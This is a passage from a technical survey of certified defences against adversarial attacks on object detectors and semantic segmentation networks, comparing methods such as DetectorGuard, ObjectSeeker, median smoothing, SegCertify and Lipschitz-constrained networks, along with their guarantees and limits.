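An attacker may want to hide an object (vanishing), change its class (mislabelling), invent an object that isn't there (fabrication) or move its box. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) adopts these three names and also tests attacks on the box coordinates.

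Work on adversarial patches has concentrated on hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, give two reasons. First, if the detector outputs no box for an object, later steps can't process that object. Second, a self-driving car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop, but it won't stop for one it fails to detect.

The second reason applies to obstacles but not to traffic signs, because a sign's class is all the information it conveys. For signs, Xiang and Mittal suggest passing the detected box to a robust image classifier. That helps only if the box contains the sign and little else, which their guarantee doesn't ensure.

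### DetectorGuard

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a robust classifier with small receptive fields. Xiang and Mittal adapted the classifier to estimate objectness, the likelihood that each location in the image contains some object. A third module compares the two outputs and raises an alert if it finds a cluster of high objectness where the detector has drawn no box. Otherwise, DetectorGuard returns the detector's boxes unchanged.

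DetectorGuard acts on a mismatch only when the robust classifier finds an object that the detector misses. If the detector finds a dog that the classifier misses, DetectorGuard keeps the box but cannot certify it. Keeping the box matters because the best robust classifier available to Xiang and Mittal lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

DetectorGuard provides certified attack detection. For a certified object, it either detects at least part of the object or raises an alert, whatever the attacker puts in the patch, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted class is correct.

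The strength of the guarantee depends on where the patch is. An "over" patch touches the object's box. A "far" patch is more than a tenth of the image's height and width away from the box, and a "close" patch is in between. All three positions matter in practice. Researchers have evaded detectors by wearing T-shirts with printed patterns, and have hidden objects using a patch far from those objects.

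In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) tested DetectorGuard with newer detectors and a square patch covering 1% of the image. Even when the patch was far from the object, DetectorGuard certified only about 30% of the objects in VOC, a benchmark with 20 everyday classes, and about 10% of those in COCO, which has 80 classes. It also raised false alerts on up to 5.2% of the clean images.

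### ObjectSeeker step by step

ObjectSeeker gives certified recovery, so it never raises an alert. Like PatchCleanser, it hides parts of the image and runs an undefended model on what remains, but its masks don't depend on the size or shape of the patch.

ObjectSeeker, by Xiang and colleagues, draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image at even distances. Each line divides the image into two parts, and ObjectSeeker masks each part in turn and runs the detector on the other. With one more run on the unmasked image, this takes 4k + 1 detector runs, or 121 at the default k = 30. A single patch lies wholly on one side of any line that doesn't cross it, so masking that side hides the patch completely. If two patches are in opposite corners, any one of these masks that hid both would also hide nearly everything else.

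The masked images produce many boxes for the same object, and ObjectSeeker reduces their number in two steps. It first filters out each box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the unmasked image covers more than a share τ (0.6 by default) of its area. It then groups the remaining boxes that largely overlap and merges each group into its union. The output is these merged boxes and all the boxes from the unmasked image.

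On a clean image, filtering removes nearly all the extra boxes and leaves the ordinary detector's result. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the detector, the unmasked image has no box that would filter out the pedestrian's boxes from the masked images, so those boxes remain.

An attacker who knows the defence can try to interfere with the filtering. The patch is visible in the unmasked image, so the proof has to hold even if the attacker controls every box found there and every box from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. The attacker can't change a masked box b_m found while the patch was hidden, but can get it discarded by producing a box that covers more than a fraction τ of it.

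That replacement box must itself overlap the object. It covers more than τ·|b_m| pixels of b_m, where |b_m| is the area of b_m. At most |b_m \ b_gt| of these pixels can lie outside the true box b_gt. The rest lie inside it, so the replacement covers more than

(τ·|b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt|

of the true box. If ObjectSeeker keeps b_m instead, the coverage is at least as good, and merging can only enlarge a box. The program therefore certifies an object if, for every allowed patch position, some mask hides the patch and produces a box of the right class for which this expression exceeds a threshold T.

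The certificate guarantees a minimum intersection over area (IoA), which is the overlap between the predicted and true boxes divided by the area of the true box alone. Certified recall is the share of true objects that have this guarantee.

### A worked example

In an image 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, a patch covering 1% of the area is about 77 pixels wide, and with k = 30 the vertical lines are 33 pixels apart. A parked car fills a box 200 pixels wide and 100 high (20,000 pixels), with its left edge at x = 283.

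If the patch covers the car's left end, from columns 284 to 361, a mask that hides everything left of the line at 363 removes the patch and leaves the right-hand 120 columns of the car visible. Suppose the detector recognises the car and draws a box exactly around this visible part, which has an area of 12,000 pixels. With τ = 0.8, the guaranteed IoA is 0.8 × 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.48. With the default τ of 0.6, it is 0.36. If 2,000 of the 12,000 pixels lay outside the true box, the guarantee would fall to 0.38 with τ = 0.8 and to 0.26 with the default.

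When the patch is in the middle of the car, the best mask leaves only 54 of the 200 columns visible, so the detector has to recognise the car from about a quarter of it. Even if it does, the guaranteed IoA with the default τ is only about 0.16. The attacker can choose the worst position, so a certificate against patches over the object must cover it.

### How many objects have a certificate

Xiang and colleagues tested the two defences on VOC, COCO and KITTI, a set of road scenes with cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The table shows the results with YOLOR, a fast one-stage detector, for one square patch covering 1% of the image and T = 0. Certified recall depends on the confidence threshold, so they set the threshold to give a clean recall of 80% on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO.

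| Dataset | System | Clean AP | Certified recall, far patch | Close patch | Patch over the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Undefended | 94.3% | – | – | – |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | Undefended | 70.3% | – | – | – |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
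| KITTI | Undefended | 93.2% | – | – | – |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

ObjectSeeker lowers clean AP by at most about 1.4 points. It certifies more objects than DetectorGuard in every position, even though its figures here also require the correct class. Ignoring the class raises these figures by up to about 3.5 points.

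Certified recall is still lowest for patches over the object. It is equally low when the attacker can place the patch anywhere in the image, so about 90% of the objects on KITTI have no certificate against such an attacker. Some of these losses are unavoidable because the patch may cover the object completely. On COCO, 47.2% of the objects are smaller than the patch. On VOC, only 9.7% are, yet ObjectSeeker certifies only 18.0% of the objects there.

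The far-patch results are better and more stable. On VOC, they barely change when the patch grows from 1% to 10% of the image. They are relevant if the attacker can put up a poster by the road but can't touch the pedestrian. They are of little use against someone who wears a patch on their own clothes to avoid being detected.

Splitting the masked images among several processors shortens the time needed for the 121 runs. With k = 10, smaller images and eight graphics cards, Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per image. On a single card, DetectorGuard is the more realistic option because it takes about twice as long as an undefended detector.

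### A box as large as the image

In the table, ObjectSeeker's certified recall on KITTI for far patches is 82.3%, higher than its clean recall of 80%. This is possible because the two figures use different standards. Clean recall requires an IoU above 0.5, while certified recall at T = 0 only requires a box of the right class to overlap the object at all.

A higher T makes the guarantee more demanding. Averaged over all values of T from 0 to 1, certified recall on VOC is 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close patches and 4.35% for patches over the object. Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 may be enough for counting objects or detecting traffic signs, but a robot steering between large obstacles might need a higher T.

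Even a T close to 1 would not be enough for that robot, because IoA doesn't penalise a box for being too large. A box covering the whole image contains every object in it, so its IoA is always 1, but its IoU with the parked car in the worked example is only about 0.03 (20,000 / 600,000). This box would leave a planner with no free path to steer along, because it shows only that a car is somewhere in the image.

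ObjectSeeker's proof allows one useless box to satisfy the certificates of several objects. If an image contains three pedestrians and a patch makes the detector draw a "pedestrian" box over the entire unmasked image, filtering removes every pedestrian box detected in the masked images, since the large box covers them all. The three pedestrians then share that one box, and all three certificates are still true. Whether an attacker can make a particular detector do this is an empirical question.

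Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that, under IoA, certified recovery is no harder to achieve than certified attack detection. Any defence that raises alerts can instead output a whole-image box for every class, which "recovers" every certified object. A defence could do this for every image and reach a certified recall of 100% for any T below 1. Its clean AP would be very low, because clean AP uses IoU, so certified recall is meaningful only alongside a good clean AP.

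They still chose IoA because it matches the aim of preventing an object from disappearing and allows a fair comparison with DetectorGuard, whose guarantee is IoA with T = 0. A patch over an object may also leave only part of it recognisable, which makes a tight box around the whole object a demanding requirement. Finally, they found IoU much harder to certify when the patch is on or near the object.

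Their alternative definitions combine three choices: recovery or attack detection, IoU or IoA, and a guarantee with or without the class. They regard recovery with IoU as the ultimate goal and built a version of ObjectSeeker that achieves it for far patches. This version treats boxes well away from the mask separately, because masking barely affects them, and filters them by IoU instead of IoA. If the masked box misses A pixels of the true box, shares B with it and has C outside it, the guaranteed IoU is

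(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C),

or 0 if this is negative. A perfect masked box with τ = 0.8, the value they used, therefore guarantees an IoU of 0.8. For an IoU above 0.5, they certified 48.3% of the objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO with YOLOR. The IoA figures for far patches were 58.9% and 41.5%, so the more useful guarantee costs roughly four to eleven points. They report no such certificates for close patches or patches over the object.

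For detection, premise 2 holds if the system only has to establish that an object of some class is present. A system that has to steer around the object needs an IoU guarantee.

### Median smoothing

Randomized smoothing can also certify box coordinates, but averaging them over noisy copies of the image gives loose bounds. Suppose an edge of a box can lie anywhere from 0 to 640 pixels and its average position is 320. With σ = 0.25 and an attack of ℓ2 size 0.36, the bound guarantees only that the average stays between about 48 and 592.

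Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. If an attack has ℓ2 size at most ε, the median of a coordinate under attack stays between two percentiles of the coordinate's values on noisy copies of the clean image:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

With the same numbers, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the middle 85% of the predictions for the edge across the copies fall between 300 and 306, no allowed attack can move the median outside that range, even if a few of the other predictions are far off.

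Median smoothing needs a vector of fixed length, but the number of boxes a detector returns can vary between noisy copies of an image. If one copy contains an extra dog, every later entry moves down a place, and the method compares the coordinates of different objects. Chiang and colleagues therefore sort the boxes by position and group them by class and image region, so that an extra dog doesn't shift the entries for cars. They pad the shorter lists with placeholder values. They also treat the class as a fifth coordinate, which is certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal.

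Once every coordinate has bounds, the program tries all 16 combinations of the extreme values and takes the lowest IoU with the true box. If that IoU exceeds 0.5, the program certifies the box. It also computes an upper limit on the number of boxes under any allowed attack and uses that limit to calculate a certified precision. The guarantee is broader than ObjectSeeker's because it covers location, class and the number of false boxes.

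But the results are weak. With the YOLOv3 detector on COCO at a radius of 0.36, smoothing reduced clean AP from 48.7% to about 32%, and certified AP was about 4%. Each image needed 2,000 detector runs. As with classifiers, such a small radius doesn't cover even a one-pixel patch.

The true robustness is probably better than 4%. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector, its recall fell by only 1.1%, which they take as a sign that the bound is loose. Their attack took only 20 steps and estimated the gradient from five noisy samples, so a stronger one might have reduced recall further.

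### Worst-case IoU by formal verification

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) consider an aircraft that has to find the runway in a camera image. They use bound propagation to obtain an interval for each coordinate of the predicted box, then compute the lowest IoU that any box within these intervals can have with the true box.

In the second step, ordinary interval arithmetic gives a loose bound on intersection over union because it bounds the intersection and the union separately. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and each predicted edge can be off by up to 8 pixels. Interval arithmetic combines an intersection of 84 × 84 pixels with a predicted box of 116 × 116, which no single prediction can produce, and gives a lower bound of 0.43. The true minimum is 0.71, which occurs when all four edges move inwards. With a threshold of 0.5, the loose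 bound is too low to certify the prediction, even though the true minimum is well above the threshold.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues found the exact minimum IoU by showing that IoU rises as any edge approaches its true position, wherever the other edges are. The minimum therefore occurs at the ends of the intervals, which leaves only a few boxes to check. It is exact for the given intervals, but those come from the first step and may be too wide.

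The tested networks are far simpler than a working detector. They have a few layers and return four coordinates for one object, so there is no class, confidence score or duplicate removal to verify. The test used 40 images of handwritten digits and 40 of a runway. The largest random noise was 0.002 per pixel value, which is about half a brightness step on a 255-step scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The other attack sets, uniform changes in brightness and contrast, are closer to real conditions in flight.

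In 2025, Nirala and Sarkar used bound propagation to train and certify a modified YOLOv2 detector on runway crops of 128×128 pixels. Lébé and colleagues consider this a step towards real detectors, but they think this line of work is not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

### LipSSD

LipSSD, from July 2026, uses Lipschitz bounds to make a detector less sensitive to changes in its input. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt SSD, a standard one-stage detector, from layers that can't amplify those changes, except for one pooling layer with a known bound. They left the final part, which computes box coordinates, unconstrained because researchers don't yet know how well Lipschitz-constrained networks can predict such numbers.

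On VOC, an attack of ℓ2 size 3 designed to make objects vanish reduced the ordinary SSD's AP from 78.7% to 2.2%. LipSSD kept 37.4% under the same attack, 41.4% under one that creates false detections and 52.0% under one that changes classes, but its clean AP was only 56.6%. The loss in clean AP was much smaller on KITTI, where SSD scored 79.8% and LipSSD 76.8%. Under a vanishing attack of size 1 on KITTI, LipSSD kept 75.9%, compared with 32.7% for SSD.

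These results are for tested attacks, and Lébé and colleagues state that LipSSD is not a certified detector. LipSSD does not bound the box coordinates, so a tiny change in the image could in principle move a box a long way. A certificate would also have to account for the score threshold and non-maximum suppression. In return, LipSSD needs no extra computation in operation, although training takes about twice as long.

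Lébé and colleagues left out transformer-based detectors because nobody has settled how to constrain the Lipschitz constant of self-attention, the operation that relates image regions to each other. ObjectSeeker and median smoothing avoid this problem because they use only the detector's output, so they can in principle be wrapped around any architecture. Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on a detector with a transformer backbone and certified 68.0% of the VOC objects against far patches.

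### Calibration of the whole list

Conformal calibration can cover more of a detector's output than most certificates do. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) use held-out images to calibrate the confidence threshold, a margin around each box, and the set of classes reported for each object. The basic method calibrates one such setting. The engineer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each image, such as the share of true objects missed. To keep the expected loss on a new image below 10% with 999 held-out images, the engineer chooses the smallest setting whose losses on those images total at most 99.

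Like other conformal guarantees, this one doesn't cover attacked images, so it doesn't rule out any of the four kinds of attack, even those the wider margins seem to address.

### Wrong boxes beside the right one

ObjectSeeker guarantees that the output contains a box of the right class, but the output may also contain boxes of the wrong class. Suppose a patch makes the detector label a stop sign "speed limit". The "stop sign" boxes from the masked images survive, because filtering only compares boxes of the same class. But the false box also stays in the output, since ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the unmasked image. The planner then receives two signs in the same place and needs a rule for choosing between them, which the certificate doesn't provide.

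A patch can also make a detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, which can make a car brake hard in front of traffic. Neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker certifies that a patch can't do this. The table compares the guarantees for objects that have a certificate.

| Certificate | Attack set | Hidden object | Wrong class | Moved box | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | One patch | Found in part, or alert | Not covered | Not covered beyond some overlap | Not covered |
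| ObjectSeeker, IoA | One patch | Found | Right class present, others possible | IoA above T | Not covered |
| ObjectSeeker, IoU | One far patch | Found | Right class present, others possible | IoU above 0.5 | Not covered |
| Median smoothing | ℓ2 changes up to 0.36 | Found | Covered | IoU above 0.5 | Number of boxes limited |
| IoU verification | Slight noise, brightness or contrast changes | Network always returns one box | No classes | IoU of at least 0.5 | Network always returns one box |

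Xiang and colleagues suggest classifying every predicted box again and removing those whose labels disagree, but they call this an empirical defence. A proof would have to show a limit on what the attacker can add, and ObjectSeeker's design makes that difficult. It protects recall by accepting a box even if only one of its 121 detector runs finds it, so an attacker can invent an object by fooling just one run in which the patch is visible.

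## What it means for a segmentation map to be certified

Semantic segmentation avoids one difficulty of object detection because its output has a fixed form. The network gives every pixel one class, such as "road", "building" or "person", so a proof doesn't have to handle boxes that appear, vanish or change places in a list. But a street image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels has 2,097,152 labels, and hardly any defence can guarantee that they all stay the same. A useful certificate therefore has to allow some changes, and whether premise 2 holds depends on which changes it allows.

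### Pixels, groups of pixels and metrics

The simplest certificate applies to one pixel i:

F(x′)ᵢ = F(x)ᵢ for all x′ in A(x).

A certified pixel keeps its predicted label under every allowed attack, so any single attack leaves the labels of all certified pixels unchanged. Researchers usually report the share of pixels that are both certified and correctly labeled.

A collective certificate bounds how many pixel labels a single attack can change. Adding up the per-pixel results gives a pessimistic bound, because it assumes that one attack could change the label of every uncertified pixel. Suppose an image is a strip of 12 pixels, a patch covers one pixel, and each label depends only on the pixel itself and its immediate neighbours. Every label could be changed by a patch in some position, so no pixel has a certificate and the per-pixel count guarantees nothing. But a patch in any one position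 can change at most three labels, so at least nine of the 12 stay unchanged, though nobody knows in advance which nine.

A certificate can also apply to a metric for one class, such as the share of its pixels that the network misses, or its IoU. The IoU of a class is the number of pixels labeled with that class in both the predicted and the true map, divided by the number labeled with it in at least one. These certificates matter because important objects can be small. A pedestrian 50 pixels wide and 150 high fills less than 0.4% of the street image, so a certificate for 99% of the pixels may not cover any part of the pedestrian.

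### The label of a covered pixel

Patch attacks on segmentation models raise the question of what the correct class is for a pixel under the patch. This question doesn't arise when a model gives the whole image a single label. If someone sticks a poster on a bus, the pixels it covers still belong to the bus. But if someone holds the poster in front of a cyclist, the pixels it covers contain no information about what is behind it.

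*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) defines recovery by comparing the attacked map with the clean one at every pixel, so a pixel covered by the patch must keep the label it had without the patch. This is reasonable when the patch covers part of a bus, but when it hides a whole cyclist, the network has to infer the cyclist from the surroundings.

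The definition also limits what anyone can certify. As with classifiers, an attacker can make two photographs identical if they differ only under the patch. If a traffic cone fits under the patch, the attacker can paint plain road over it, so a network that labels the empty road correctly can't have recovery certificates for the cone's pixels. In the street image, a patch covering 0.5% of the area is about 102 pixels square, larger than many distant signs and pedestrians.

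A definition that required correct labels only outside the patch would avoid this problem, but a planner would then need the patch's location.

### Demasked Smoothing

PatchCleanser hides the patch under a mask and classifies what remains. This doesn't carry over directly to segmentation, because the hidden pixels need labels too. Yatsura and colleagues' defence, Demasked Smoothing, therefore fills in the hidden pixels with an inpainting model, a network that reconstructs missing parts of an image from the rest. It then runs any ordinary segmentation network on the completed image.

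For certified recovery, the program divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked versions. The first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, so each column is visible in exactly one version. A patch touches at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two versions. The program inpaints and segments all five, then gives each pixel the label with the most votes.

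If all five votes for a pixel agree on the clean image, at least three of them survive any attack, so the label stays the same. More generally, if a patch can affect T of K versions, a unanimous vote certifies the label when K ≥ 2T + 1. With two patches, T doubles to four, so the defence needs nine versions, each showing only about a ninth of the image.

For certified attack detection, the output is the ordinary segmentation of the unmasked image. The program also applies each mask from a covering mask set of vertical strips, inpaints and segments each masked version, and raises an alert at each pixel where any resulting map disagrees with the ordinary one.

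The proof applies the argument for a single round of masks on a classifier to each pixel. The mask that hides the patch gives the pixel the same label on the clean and attacked images. If there is no alert at that pixel on either image, the ordinary map also gives it that label on both.

Yatsura and colleagues tested the defence on ADE20K, a benchmark of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes. The table shows their results for the segmentation network BEiT-B. Mean IoU is the average IoU over all classes, and certified recall is the share of a class's pixels that have a certificate and the right label.

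| Guarantee | Patch size | Clean mean IoU | Certified and correct pixels | Certified recall, all classes | Certified recall, large classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack detection | 1% | 53.1% | 63.6% | 32.6% | 57.3% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | 24.9% | 46.2% | 13.0% | 41.3% |

Recovery more than halves the mean IoU even without an attack, because the network has to segment images in which the inpainting model generated four fifths of the content. Leaving the gaps black is far worse. In a test with another network, Swin, on 200 images, replacing inpainting with black gaps reduced the share of certified and correct pixels from 47.1% to 18.6% for recovery and from 62.9% to 21.2% for attack detection.

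Average recall is only 13.0%, compared with 46.2% of pixels, because large surfaces account for most of the pixels. The large classes in the table, such as road, building and sky, fill on average more than a fifth of the images they appear in. Vertical columns suit these classes because a column usually crosses ground, buildings and sky, while a horizontal row may contain only one of them. With rows, the share of pixels certified for recovery falls to 31.7%.

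Another of their experiments shows that the share of pixels certified and correct can be a poor measure of segmentation quality. They adapted de-randomized smoothing, a classifier defence that shows the network one strip of the image at a time, and left the rest black instead of inpainting it. The segmentation network classified the black areas as wall and gave that label to nearly all of most images. Its mean IoU was 0.42%, yet 28% of the pixels were certified and correct, because ADE20K contains many walls.

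### Alerts on clean images

The mean IoU of 53.1% for attack detection is the undefended network's figure, and alerts don't lower it, so it doesn't show how much of the map a planner would have to discard. Yatsura and colleagues report a separate false alert ratio of 20.0%, the fraction of correctly classified pixels that raise an alert on a clean image. They also exclude every pixel with an alert from their share of certified pixels.

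With this many false alerts, an alert doesn't establish that an attack is under way. A car that stopped whenever any pixel triggered an alert would be stopped most of the time. It could instead treat those pixels as unknown, but it would then lose part of its view even when there is no attack, and a patch could enlarge the unknown area.

The defence is also slow. Yatsura and colleagues needed about 1.2 hours on five data-centre graphics cards to certify recovery for the 2,000 validation images, and 2 hours for attack detection. This is roughly 2.2 and 3.6 seconds per image, or 11 and 18 seconds on a single card.

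### Two million tests at once

Randomized smoothing can certify segmentation against ℓ2 attacks by taking a separate vote at each pixel across noisy copies of the image. If the image's radius were the smallest pixel radius, one uncertain pixel at the edge of a kerb could reduce it to zero. SegCertify, which Fischer, Baader and Vechev published in 2021, avoids this by fixing a threshold τ. It abstains at every pixel where it can't show that the winning label's share p is above τ, and certifies all the other pixels at the same radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(τ).

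Each pixel requires a statistical test, and the chances of error add up. In an image with 2,097,152 pixels, if every test had a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate, there could be about 2,100 false certificates. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false certificate in the image to 0.1%, each test can have an error probability of only about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

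When τ = 0.75, a label whose true share is 0.75 or less has a probability of at most 0.75ⁿ of appearing in all n noisy copies. This bound falls below 0.001 at n = 25, so 25 unanimous copies are enough to certify one pixel. The bound falls below 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ at n = 75, so two million pixels need 75 copies, only three times as many.

The correction mainly affects pixels whose labels vary across the copies. With 100 copies, a pixel tested alone passes if at most 11 copies give it a different label, but with the correction it passes only if at most two do. SegCertify uses a step-down correction, which is slightly less strict because it relaxes the limit for the remaining pixels as the clearest pixels pass.

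Abstentions are therefore most frequent at the boundaries between objects. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, ran SegCertify on Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes with 19 classes. It abstained at 19.3% of the pixels on object boundaries and at 5.1% of the others. With σ = 0.25 and a small radius of 0.17, it certified the correct label for 89% of all pixels, close to the 90% that the undefended network labelled correctly. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.34, it certified only 41%, partly because Anani and colleagues had trained the network for the lower noise level.

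The SegCertify paper states its guarantee as if the abstaining model returned the same label for every attack within the radius. The smoothing formula supports a slightly weaker guarantee. If a label has 76% of the vote on the clean image, an attack just inside the radius can lower its share to about 51%. The label still wins the vote, but SegCertify would abstain on the attacked image because 51% is below the 75% threshold. To be sure of staying above the threshold, the label needs about 91% of the vote on the clean image. Apart from the small permitted error, an attacker within the radius can't make SegCertify return a different label at a certified pixel, but may be able to make it abstain.

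### Coarser labels instead of abstentions

Abstaining discards useful information when the model's labels for a pixel differ only in detail across the noisy copies. If the model labels a pixel "car" in 50 copies and "truck" in 50 others, neither class reaches 75%, but every label is a type of vehicle.

Anani and colleagues arrange the classes in a tree. For example, "bus" belongs to "vehicle", which belongs to "dynamic obstacle". Their program first uses a few noisy copies of the image to measure how far the most likely class leads the runner-up at each pixel. The smaller the lead, the coarser the label it tries to certify. It then tests that label on fresh copies, because reusing the first ones would invalidate the test.

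A program could certify every pixel by giving it a label that covers all 19 classes, so Anani and colleagues also introduce a score that is higher for more precise labels. A correct certified label that covers G classes scores 1 − log G / log 19, so a single class scores 1 and a label that covers two classes scores about 0.76. An abstention scores 0. On Cityscapes, the hierarchical method scores only slightly higher than SegCertify, for example 0.44 instead of 0.41 with σ = 0.5. It reduces abstentions more, from 26% to 15%.

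Whether a coarser label is enough depends on its use. A car that only has to brake may not need to distinguish a truck from a bus, but it may need to distinguish a parked vehicle from a person, and the label "dynamic obstacle" covers both.

### Random changes and chosen ones

The method in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, September 2025) leaves far fewer pixels uncertified. It randomly samples images from the ℓ2 ball around the original, runs the network on each, and uses conformal calibration to set an interval for every class score. A pixel is certified if the lower end of the interval for its original class is above the upper ends of all the others. The table compares the share of Cityscapes pixels that each method fails to certify, averaged over 200 images.

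| Noise σ | Threshold τ | Radius | SegCertify | Hierarchical labels | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 14% | 10% | 0.068% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 22% | 18% | 0.073% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

Unlike the other two columns, the last column means that, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99% of changes drawn uniformly from the ball leave the labels of all passing pixels unchanged. An attacker can search for a change in the remaining 1% instead of drawing one at random. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a distribution of changes, and they leave worst-case distributions to future work.

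The difference is very large in high dimensions. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values, so a random change typically has only about 1/2,500 of its length in the direction that lowers a class score fastest (2,500 is roughly the square root of 6.3 million). This fits the last column, which hardly changes while the radius grows almost fivefold. The method may be useful for sensor noise, but it provides no certificate against an attack. It also takes about 210 seconds per image.

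### One budget for all pixels

SegCertify proves nothing about the pixels at which it abstains, although a single attack may be unable to change them all. Localized smoothing, by Schuchardt and colleagues, computes a collective certificate by using the fact that each label depends mostly on nearby parts of the image. An attack that concentrates its changes at one end of a street can change the other end less. The method requires a great deal of computation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites a reported time of 1,204 seconds, about 20 minutes, for one Cityscapes image with 153,600 noisy copies.

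Massena and colleagues obtain a collective certificate much faster with a Lipschitz bound. They rebuilt DeepLabV3, a standard convolutional segmentation network, so that a change of size ε in the image moves the whole output, meaning all the class scores of all the pixels taken together, by at most L·ε. Suppose the top score at one pixel leads the runner-up by m. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other by m/2 each, which moves the output by m/√2. The pixel's label is therefore safe within the radius

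R = m / (√2 · L).

The bound applies to the whole output, so the attacker has to divide one budget among the pixels. An attack of size ε can change the labels of a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². To find the largest possible set, the program adds pixels in order of increasing radius until the next one would push the sum above ε². This is an easy case of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack as many items as possible within a weight limit.

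For example, if ten pixels each have a radius of 0.1 and the attack has size 0.2, the per-pixel count guarantees nothing, because every pixel could change when checked on its own. But each change uses 0.01 of a budget of 0.04, so a single attack can change at most four pixels, and the certificate guarantees that at least six keep their labels. To bound pixel accuracy, the program gives pixels that are already wrong a radius of 0, so they count as lost from the start.

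The bound is still conservative because it assumes an attacker can cause any change in the output up to size L·ε, including many that no change to the image can produce.

### Six hundred times faster

On Cityscapes images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, Massena and colleagues guarantee an average pixel accuracy of 81.8% at radius 0.1 and 77.3% at radius 0.17. They report that each certificate needs one forward pass and takes less than 0.1 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. SegCertify on an unconstrained network reached 83.1% at radius 0.1 with 80 passes and 84.8% at radius 0.17 with 120, but took a little over a minute per image, about 600 times as long.

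The extra passes can't account for all of that factor. Massena and colleagues note that SegCertify also spends time on the statistical test for every pixel. But for a given threshold and 80 noisy copies, the result of a binomial test depends only on how many copies agree, so a table with 81 entries would cover all million pixels. A better implementation should narrow the gap considerably, though smoothing would still need dozens of passes. A camera running at 30 frames per second captures three frames in 0.1 seconds.

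The constraint on the network also reduces clean accuracy. When Massena and colleagues trained the constrained network for accuracy, it labelled 92.1% of the Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the same architecture without the constraint. The mean IoU fell much further, from 64.6% to 51.8%. This version's predictions were still too brittle to certify at a useful radius, so for the certificates they trained another version with larger margins and even lower accuracy.

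A radius of 0.1 allows an attacker to change at most 650 of the image's 3.1 million colour values by one brightness step each. Like the smoothing radii, these radii are far too small to cover a sticker attack.

### From pixel accuracy to people

The same sorting method can bound the share of a class's pixels that the network misses. Massena and colleagues applied it to a network that marks polyps in endoscope images. At radius 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network misses at most 61% of the polyp pixels, and at radius 0.3 the limit rose to 87%.

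IoU requires one more step, because an attacker can lower it either by removing the class from true pixels or by adding it elsewhere. If the network correctly labels all 100 pixels of a person, removing 20 gives an IoU of 80/100, or 0.80, while adding 20 false ones gives 100/120, or about 0.83. The program tries each way of dividing the attacker's budget between removals and additions and keeps the lowest IoU, which takes about 8 milliseconds per Cityscapes image.

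Demasked Smoothing has no comparable certificate. Yatsura and colleagues found that it gives no useful bound on IoU, because any uncertified pixel might be assigned to the class being evaluated.

For the class "person" on Cityscapes, the Lipschitz network had an IoU of 47.4% on clean images. The guaranteed IoU was 31.8% at radius 0.01, 11.4% at radius 0.05 and 3.8% at radius 0.1. An attack of radius 0.01 could change only six colour values by one step each. People fill so few pixels that an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on them. The average pixel accuracy hardly reflects this, and its guaranteed value is still 81.8% at radius 0.1.

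The true worst case may be much better than 3.8%. When Massena and colleagues attacked a similar network on 500 pictures of pets, its pixel accuracy stayed above the certified value, and the gap grew with the size of the attack. Until someone proves a tighter bound, premise 2 holds for segmentation only in systems that need guarantees about large surfaces such as road and sky. A planner that relies on the map to avoid pedestrians needs a guarantee for the class "person", which current certificates are too weak to provide.

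## Certifying several perception tasks together

A planner may need the van's bounding box, the free road beside it and the label of the sign ahead, all from the same camera frame, to pass a parked van. Premise 3 requires guarantees that hold for all these outputs together and over time. A joint guarantee is demanding even within a single frame, and it is easy to confuse with two weaker claims.

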